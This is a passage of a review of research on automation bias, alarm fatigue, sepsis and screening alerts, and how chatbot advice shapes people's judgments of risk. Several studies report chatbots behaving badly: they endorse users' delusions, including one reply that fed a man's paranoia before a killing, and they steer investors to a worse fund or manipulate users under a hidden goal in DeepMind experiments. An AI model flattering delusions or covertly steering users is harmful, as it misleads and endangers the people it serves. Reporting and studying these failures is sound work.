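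Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) observed both errors in a simulated flight task. Participants with a usually reliable automated aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, while participants with only the instruments responded to 97% of them. When the aid recommended an action that contradicted the instruments, participants followed it about 65% of the time.

Specialists make these errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The original study also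 found that inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to accept a suggested rating that was too high, which would mean needless tests.

These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary work, because the researchers first built up trust in the system and then made it wrong in 30% of cases. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of real electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and about 10% of the patients received unnecessary drugs, including blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

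### Ignoring alarms after false ones

The opposite response is the cry-wolf effect, in which people discount a warning because earlier ones were false. In a laboratory study by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995), most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were real. When 25% of alarms were real, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. This is a poor strategy if missing a real alarm is much worse than checking a false one, because the person should then respond every time.

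In Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a decision aid. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice. Unlike a plain alarm, a probability lets people tell a strong warning from a weak one.

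The best-known field evidence comes from tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different shares of false warnings. After controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They did not observe whether people took shelter, so something else about these areas could explain part of the difference. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done and found less protective action in counties with more false alarms. Residents' impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the actual rates.

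The effect does not always appear. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that a false alarm over Hurricane Bertha in 1996 had little influence on whether South Carolina residents evacuated when Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast weeks later. Hurricanes are rare and people can follow their approach on the news for days, so residents did not have to rely on the official warning alone.

In hospitals, the sheer number of alarms can cause alarm fatigue, in which staff become less likely to respond. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made clinicians about 30% less likely to accept a reminder. But clinicians did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, which suggests that overload and repetition mattered more than a gradual loss of sensitivity.

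The emergency physician Karin Molander told Scientific American that some warning programs produce so many false alarms that staff turn off the alert without acknowledging it. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* describes a sepsis alert at one large health system that included a link to a short lesson on sepsis treatment. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, and staff viewed the lesson 30 times. This is better evidence that staff ignored the link than that they ignored the alert, because busy staff may skip a lesson and still examine the patient.

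### When people follow and when they ignore

People tend to follow a system that has usually been right and is hard to check. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that junior and non-specialist clinicians more often agree with wrong AI advice, and that people defer more when advice is harder to verify.

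Frequent mistakes have the opposite effect if people see them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw a system make errors, even when it was performing as well as expected. People may respond to errors without knowing exactly what is wrong. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment, 260 participants reviewed an algorithm's ratings of job applicants. Those who saw biased ratings changed more of them, although about 60% did not notice the bias when asked about it.

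Reducing false alarms should make people respond more often, but it may also make them check less and miss more of the remaining errors. The stakes also affect how people respond, which may be why the principal at Kenwood High School acted on a gun alert even though few earlier alerts had needed the police.

The same workplace can have staff who ignore alarms and staff who rely too much on their absence. *Deciding with the machine*, a commentary on nursing, describes a nurse who dismisses sepsis alerts by reflex after weeks of false ones, and a novice who delays reporting a patient's decline because "the system did not flag anything". These are illustrations rather than data, but they show why a hospital can't judge an alarm only by how often staff act on it.

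### Sepsis alerts in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses, so hospitals have strong reasons to use a sensitive alarm. The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used alarms, is built into the patient-record software of the American company Epic Systems. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model's first version caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

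In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of a sepsis prediction model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set the cut-off at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients then developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the old version.

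Differences in specificity between sites had a large effect on the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the patients analysed had sepsis, specificity was 96%, and 20% of flagged patients developed sepsis. At the University of Michigan, sepsis was more than twice as common, at 4.1%, but specificity was only 83% and 13% of flagged patients developed it.

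These figures count each patient once, although the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same person repeatedly. Counting individual alerts, Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that starts within 12 hours. The share of correct alerts may also be somewhat inflated, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert could itself prompt those orders. But sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

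Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided that problem by studying the model at three Boston-area hospitals while staff could not see its output. They found about 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted predictions. They also tested muting further alerts for eight hours after one fires, a common remedy for alarm fatigue. With muting, the model's ability to separate patients who would soon develop sepsis from the rest fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. An early false alarm could mute the alert when the patient later became ill.

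The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia, which covered 60,055 patients, is the largest randomised test of whether sepsis alerts save lives. According to Critical Care Reviews, wards switched from hidden to visible alerts in random order. The alerts followed a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and mental state, so the trial tests the effect of an automated alarm rather than of AI prediction.

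In-hospital mortality was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for differences between wards and over time, mortality was 15% lower with visible alerts. Adjustment was necessary because the trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had the disease on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. The benefit appears only after adjustment, so it depends heavily on the statistical model.

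SCREEN also found signs of unnecessary treatment. Among patients who triggered an alert, 80.8% started new antibiotics when staff could see the alert and 72.2% when they could not. Across all patients, the adjusted odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use, were 30% higher with visible alerts, and the odds of starting dialysis were 20% higher. The trial can't establish that unnecessary treatment caused these harms.

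Trials of machine-learning alerts have had mixed results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* reports one in which visible warnings of septic shock barely changed the rate of early treatment (39.0% and 38.9%). *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a Thai trial in which the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. It also describes a trial in which an early-warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3.

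Kshatri (2026) reports in *From AUC to Action* that sepsis alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality across 22 emergency-department studies. The original analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, found no publication bias in the mortality results but substantial publication bias in the results on how quickly patients received antibiotics.

What staff do after an alarm may explain some of the variation. One hospital alert for patients who were getting worse also prompted a nurse and a doctor to meet about the case. Among patients near the alert's cut-off, the alert and meeting were associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share who later needed more intensive care. A short meeting lets staff act on the warning without treating every patient it flags.

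### More cancers found without more false alarms

AI can sometimes catch more real dangers without many more false alarms. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026), breast screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference was not statistically significant.

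In an earlier report on the trial, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) counted the women called back for more tests. With AI support, radiologists recalled 1,110 women and found 338 cancers. Without it, they recalled 1,027 women, from a group of almost the same size, and found 262. AI support therefore led to 76 more cancers found and only 7 more false alarms (772 compared with 765). About 30% of the women recalled with AI support had cancer, although fewer than 1% of all the women screened did.

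The AI scored each mammogram, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. A high score led to a closer look, but a radiologist, not the AI, decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. This process also reduced the number of readings by 44%, so the extra detection did not come from more work.

The trial showed that the combined system did better overall. Radiologists may still have followed the AI when it was wrong, so this result doesn't contradict Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. It is less certain how much the women benefited, because some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm.

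### Military warning

Real attacks are so rare that most alarms from almost any military warning system will be false. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a nuclear attack on a given night, and a warning system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm one night in 1,000. Only about 1% of its alarms would be right. Waiting could be disastrous if the alarm is real, but launching missiles in response to a false one would start a nuclear war.

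Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm to his superiors, though he could not have been sure it was one. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he later told David Hoffman of The Washington Post (1999) that he doubted anyone would start a war with only five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov's decision does not show that other officers would have done the same.

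People have also made fatal mistakes both by trusting military systems and by rejecting them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In both, Patriot missile crews relied on automated settings that had misidentified friendly aircraft. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

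Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries use such advice. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice could be right or wrong. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most.

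Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching is sensible when the advice is right, so switching rates alone don't show who trusted the AI too much.

In a newer comparison, Kahn and colleagues distinguished between right and wrong advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier study. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the source of advice as well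 tested, but the description made little difference to the comparison group.

The study probably overstates how often people rejected correct AI advice. It reports that both groups did so in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. But the number of trials matches what we would expect if the researchers counted every easy round with AI advice, including those in which a participant had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

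Cadets already did better during practice (77% correct, compared with 52%), but the difference in following wrong advice remained after adjustment for this. Their training may have helped, but the difference could also come from the kind of person who attends West Point or from the three years between the surveys. The results also combine wrong advice that a friendly aircraft was hostile with wrong advice that an enemy was friendly, so they do not show whether AI advice made anyone more ready to shoot.

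## How advice from chatbots changes users' judgments of risk

Unlike an alarm, which gives one signal, a chatbot can explain why something is dangerous, raise dangers the user had not thought of, and keep answering objections. This can change how likely or severe a harm seems, or whether the user makes a judgment at all, even when nobody has told the model to frighten or reassure anyone.

### Severity in health advice

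Liu, Guo and Wan, in *From collective human opinions to AI algorithms* (2026), compared GPT-4's judgments of health risks with people's, then tested how people respond to advice from each. In the first experiment, 60 people rated the risk of 60 health behaviours, and GPT-4 produced 30 sets of ratings over repeated runs with different randomness settings. GPT-4 rated the behaviours as riskier than people did because it judged the outcomes to be worse, not more likely.

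In the threshold model, people who believe a harm is worse consider a precaution worthwhile at a lower probability of that harm. Adding accurate probabilities to the chatbot's answers would not correct this lower threshold.

Liu and colleagues call the difference an overestimate, but people's opinions are a poor standard of accuracy. The 1978 study of causes of death showed that people can be badly wrong about what is dangerous, so GPT-4 may be closer to the truth for some behaviours. The 30 runs also show only how much one older model's answers vary, and other models might answer differently.

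In the second experiment, 60 participants judged which health behaviours posed lower risk, and could revise their judgments after advice from AI or a group of peers. They preferred human advice only when the behaviours were less threatening. When the behaviours were more threatening, participants who accepted AI advice that contradicted their own view changed their beliefs more than those who followed human advice.

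If this held generally, chatbots would have more influence on how people judge the dangers that worry them most. But a study of 60 people is too small to settle it, and could have missed a modest preference for human advice that remained in the higher-threat condition. People who accepted the AI's advice may also have been less sure of their first answer, which would explain why they changed their minds more.

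The difficulty of the comparisons could also explain the result. In three online experiments, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021, *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*) found that people relied more on algorithms, relative to other people, as tasks became harder. If the more dangerous behaviours were harder to compare, participants may have turned to AI for that reason.

In a larger experiment, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, about 1,500 American adults judged advice from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The source explained only about 3% of the variation in how credible the advice seemed and 1% of the variation in whether participants thought someone should take it. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports that qualities of the advice itself, such as whether it seemed intuitive, often mattered more. A chatbot's influence on perceived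 risk therefore probably depends more on what it advises than on whether people know the advice came from AI.

### Steering people between two funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, measured how much a chatbot can influence a decision that has a correct answer. Participants had 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. They first chose a fixed amount to invest every period, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%.

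If *β* is the purchase fee, *α* is the fee on the final value and *G* is the index's cumulative growth over the six investments, the payout is

(*x* − *β*) × (1 − *α*) × *G*.

*G* is the same for both funds, so which fund is better depends only on the amount invested, *x*. On an investment of 45 units, the first fund pays 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 times *G* and the second pays 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 times *G*. On 100 units, the second pays more (91.2 times *G* compared with 89.2). The first fund is better for investments below about 66.7 units and the second for larger ones, whatever the market does.

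Of 300 investors who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Other investors could consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or a human adviser. The researchers randomly chose which fund the chatbot would promote and paid human advisers a commission if the investor chose a particular fund.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
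|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Human who reported working as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of investors who chose the better fund by about 24 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and cut it by about 29 points when it promoted the worse one, usually after a single message from the investor. Even people who did well on their own were easy to mislead. Among those who had invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48.4% did so when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one.

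Telling investors that the bank could profit from their choice made no measurable difference. But the investors did not know which fund would earn the bank a bonus, so they could not tell which way to correct for the bias. A warning that named the fund might work better.

The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer people very effectively, but not whether it can make them take more or less risk, because investors had set how much to put into the index before they received advice, and the better fund was better for cautious and bold people alike. The advisers mostly talked about fees and rarely mentioned risk. The researchers had also told the chatbot what to promote, so the results don't show how often ordinary advice is wrong. When they asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time.

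### Warnings about medicines but not tests

A trial at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, gives better evidence of what happens when nobody chooses which way the advice leans. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered a medical chatbot to outpatients who had booked appointments, typically a day ahead. Their comparison covered 11,666 visits to doctors who saw both patients who had been offered the chatbot and patients who had not.

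The chatbot gave cautions about medicines much more often than about diagnostic tests. It included a caution in 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. It recommended diagnostic tests without any caution in 94.5% of its discussions of them.

Patients' treatment changed in the same direction. Offering patients a chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it. If they account for the whole difference, using it lowered the prescription share by about 27 points and raised the testing share by about 16.

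The changes were largest among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere, which suggests that patients brought the advice into the consultation. But Chen and colleagues did not measure how dangerous patients thought the medicines were. Some patients may have become more worried about side effects, while others may simply have asked for the test the chatbot suggested.

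It is also unclear whether the patients were better off. Doctors in China often overprescribe, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been useful. Total spending did not change significantly. Patients with the chatbot were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, which could mean that they were better or that they felt less need for follow-up.

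Chen and colleagues think the chatbot's caution comes from developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a harmful drug than over an unnecessary test. They sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of mentions, but the figure for medicines ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues argue that medical evidence alone would not produce such different answers.

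Some of that range comes from how the answers were classified. GPT-4o often wrote that a doctor might prescribe something, which counted as recommending the medicine without caution. Liability is not the only possible explanation for suggesting a test before a drug, because a careful doctor who couldn't examine the patient might do the same.

Not all chatbots avoid recommending medicines. *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 384 consultations between simulated patients and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot. ERNIE Bot recommended unnecessary tests in 91.9% of them and unnecessary medicines in 57.8%. The tendency to recommend tests seems more common across chatbots than the reluctance to recommend medicines.

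### Order, detail and tone

Patients in Sichuan mentioned medicines in 11% of their messages to a chatbot, which mentioned them in 59% of its replies. What a chatbot mentions can change perceived risk, and the order in which it lists things may too. Virginia Kwan and colleagues (2012) found that people rated their own risk of an illness higher when a checklist grouped its common symptoms together than when rare symptoms separated them. The study did not involve chatbots, but a chatbot also has to list symptoms and possible illnesses in some order.

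Users may well remember a frightening possibility that appears near the top of an answer. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, web searches can already worsen health anxiety by prominently showing severe or unlikely conditions. A chatbot can go further by tailoring its description of the worst case to the user's age, symptoms and family. Research on availability suggests such detail will make the danger seem more likely, though this is an inference from older experiments.

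A confident tone can make people trust a warning or a reassurance more than they should. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Someone who reads a long explanation of why a lump is probably harmless may therefore decide not to have it examined.

Chatbots can also influence people's perception of risk by seeming human. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested different designs of a financial adviser chatbot with 1,256 people. Those who saw the chatbot as more human-like had more trust in its competence and more emotional trust in it, and both kinds of trust were associated with lower perceived risk. Among people with little financial knowledge, seeing the chatbot as more human-like was linked to lower perceived risk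 through trust in its competence, but among those with a lot of knowledge, it was associated with higher perceived risk.

In this study, "risk" means the risk of following the chatbot's advice, not the risk of an outside danger. A human-like chatbot may therefore make a novice less cautious by recommending a volatile stock, or more cautious by recommending that they sell everything. The central measure was how human each participant thought the chatbot was. The researchers could influence this perception but not assign it, and people who already trust chatbots may be more inclined to see them as human.

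### Users who are already anxious

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. If someone asks whether a twitching eyelid could be a sign of brain disease, a chatbot may take the fear seriously and list reasons for it. It may also agree with someone who hopes their chest pain is only stress. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) describes chatbots that suggested heartburn was probably benign without considering the patient's history.

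Reassurance can also harm people with health anxiety. Paul Salkovskis and Hilary Warwick argued in 1986 that it relieves the fear briefly but keeps the person checking, because the relief rewards asking again. A chatbot will keep answering long after a doctor or relative would have tired of the questions. This concern is plausible, but it comes from clinical theory developed long before today's chatbots.

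The most serious reports involve delusions. Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) described a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She was also short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant, so the chatbot was only one possible cause. In August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported a case closer to risk perception. A Connecticut man who believed people were plotting against him told ChatGPT that his mother had become angry when he switched off a printer. The chatbot replied that her reaction was consistent with someone protecting a surveillance device. He later killed her and himself.

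In a less extreme example, HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* quotes a clinician who had seen patients in tears because a chatbot had told them they had six to twelve months to live. Cases like these show that chatbots can support unfounded fears, but not how often this happens, because nobody writes case reports about people a chatbot calmed down.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 800 million users, that would be about 560,000 people a week. But the estimate counts people who showed signs while using ChatGPT, including some who would have had the same symptoms without it.

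In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which a simulated user became increasingly delusional. The models tended to support the delusions and offered safety advice in only about a third of the replies where it was needed. Because no real users took part, the experiment could not measure how much that support strengthens a person's belief.

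### When advice changes little

A large trial of medical advice from chatbots found no improvement in people's decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what kind of care each problem required, from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

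When given the full descriptions, the models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average. People using the models chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group, and were worse than that group at naming a condition that could explain the symptoms.

All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. A randomly chosen GPT-4o user had about a 54% chance of picking a more urgent option than a randomly chosen member of the control group (counting ties as half; 50% would mean no difference). This difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the comparisons with three models. Even if the effect is real, a little more caution would have been an improvement.

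Much of the problem came from the conversations between users and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Small changes in wording also strongly affected the models' answers. Two people described a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received the correct advice to get emergency care. GPT-4o told the other that it might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested resting in a dark, quiet room, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

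Users then had trouble sorting good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were shorter but only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%. Testing a model on its own is therefore a poor way to predict what its users will do. The test of ChatGPT Health has the same limitation, although it found serious errors. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports unnecessarily urgent advice in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care, well above the 35% given in some accounts.

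The study used models from 2024, and newer ones are likely to give better advice. Participants imagined their symptoms, so they may have been less worried than real patients. The Sichuan trial measured whether care changed, not whether it became more correct, so the two results are compatible. The Sichuan patients were also mostly rural and probably had less access to other medical information than the British control group.

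People often act on a chatbot's advice in everyday life. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of a control group who had only talked about hobbies, which suggests that the first figure partly reflects a general tendency to say yes. More than 60% followed advice even when the stakes were high.

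The advice had no lasting benefit for well-being compared with talking about hobbies. The study did not measure perceived risk, so it shows only that people are willing to act on what a chatbot suggests. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review, cites a study in which a tool was too cautious with 10 of 126 people, directing them to more urgent care than they needed. Six of the 10 intended to go.

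### Warnings and expressions of uncertainty

Most chatbots display a short notice that AI can make mistakes, but warnings within the answers have become rare. EMARKETER describes a study in which 26% of models' answers to medical questions carried a disclaimer in 2022 and 1% did in 2025.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more informative warnings work better. They randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic notice or a series of cards about the risks of language models. Some cards covered general risks, others covered health risks, and some also explained how the models produce errors. Everyone then read the same prepared conversations on five health topics, including diabetes and loneliness.

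The cards lowered trust in language models for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the health-specific cards lowered it more. They did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. People who knew more about AI were more confident after seeing the cards than after the generic notice, while people who disliked analytical thinking were less confident. Participants preferred language models to a web search for emotional companionship, whichever warning they saw.

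Lower trust is useful only if the chatbot is wrong. Someone who learns to doubt chatbots in general may ignore one that correctly says to call an ambulance. Zhou and colleagues measured trust and confidence rather than medical decisions, so they could not test whether this happens. The people who saw cards also had to rate each one and write about it, and that extra attention may have contributed to the effect.

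Warnings can also appear during a conversation. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool in which a second language model, usually from another company, checks each reply for problems such as overconfidence, flattery and users' reliance on medical advice. The tool marks the passage and explains the concern. Nearly all of the 45 people who used it for two weeks said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in how participants used chatbots.

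Changing the answer itself may do more than adding a warning. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. A model helps users most if it expresses doubt only when it is likely to be wrong.

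Too much hedging can also make people less careful. For example, a person due for cancer screening may not go without a clear recommendation. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) found that language models departed from American guidelines on preventive care mainly because they avoided definite statements, although newer models did much better.

*CARE-Bench* suggests that when a user describes symptoms vaguely, it may be better for the model to ask a few targeted questions and give a brief safety warning than to give a long answer that mixes home remedies with reasons to go to hospital. In 7 of the 16 British conversations that began with incomplete information, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked.

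## Deliberate use of fear to influence decisions

In most of the conversations described so far, nobody had told the chatbot to frighten its user. But health campaigns, insurance sellers and fraudsters all frighten people on purpose, and any of them can now use a language model to do this and to answer people's questions and objections. Some of this influence is legitimate. A campaign that scares people into wearing seat belts probably benefits them.

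### Warning people and manipulating them

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and works only if they hold up under the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's reasoning. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion instead forcibly restricts a person's options.

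Suppose someone wants to sell the shopkeeper flood barriers. Showing her the river's flood records is rational persuasion, and showing her a forged forecast is deception. Showing her real photographs of ruined shops and rushing her so that she doesn't ask how often floods happen is manipulation, even though it involves no false statements. Threatening to smash her windows unless she buys is coercion.

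*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the research, gives the example of a model that uses fear to pressure someone into an ill-informed health decision. This is manipulative because of the pressure and the missing information. Fear alone doesn't make a message manipulative, since an honest warning can be just as frightening. A frightening message is legitimate if the threat is real, the message doesn't exaggerate it, and the advised action helps.

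The last condition is easy to overlook because a warning can be accurate in every detail about the river and still lead the shopkeeper to buy barriers that stop too few floods to justify their price.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish between harm done by the process of manipulation and harm done by its outcome. In their view, manipulation wrongs a person even if it fails or leads to a good decision, whereas European Union law prohibits it only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

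### When fear changes behaviour

A fear appeal is a message that stresses a threat to change what someone believes or does. The best-known theory of how these messages work is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* explains that, in this model, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems serious enough, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the advised action would work and whether they could carry it out.

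People who see a serious threat try to reduce the danger if they also see an action they can take ("danger control" in the model). If they see no workable response, they try to reduce their fear instead ("fear control"). For example, a driver who sees no workable way to stop texting might decide that he is skilled enough to do it safely.

In the threshold model, making a harm seem likelier or worse can only bring someone closer to taking a precaution, but in Witte's model it can fail or even have the opposite effect if the person doesn't believe they can take the precaution.

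*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the main meta-analysis, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the fear appeal would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the appeal had no effect.

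Fear appeals had a larger effect when the message depicted a severe threat to which the audience was susceptible, included a statement about efficacy, and asked for a one-time action. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which is evidence against the more pessimistic predictions of Witte's model.

Critics think this result is too favourable. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. In the six that qualified, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Six experiments are too few to rule out a small effect at low efficacy, but the contrast with 248 samples shows how little of this research was designed to test the theory on behaviour.

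Vaccination research has the same gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

One reason may be that fear doesn't determine what people do next. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, who argued that we can't predict just from knowing someone is afraid whether they will sell their shares, check the weather or run.

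Most of this research used fixed messages, such as leaflets and films. A chatbot could suggest an easier action when someone says the recommended one is too hard, so it might give them a sense of efficacy that a poster cannot. This would help a fraudster as much as an honest health service.

### The DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. About a third of participants read static cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. Under "explicit steering", the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

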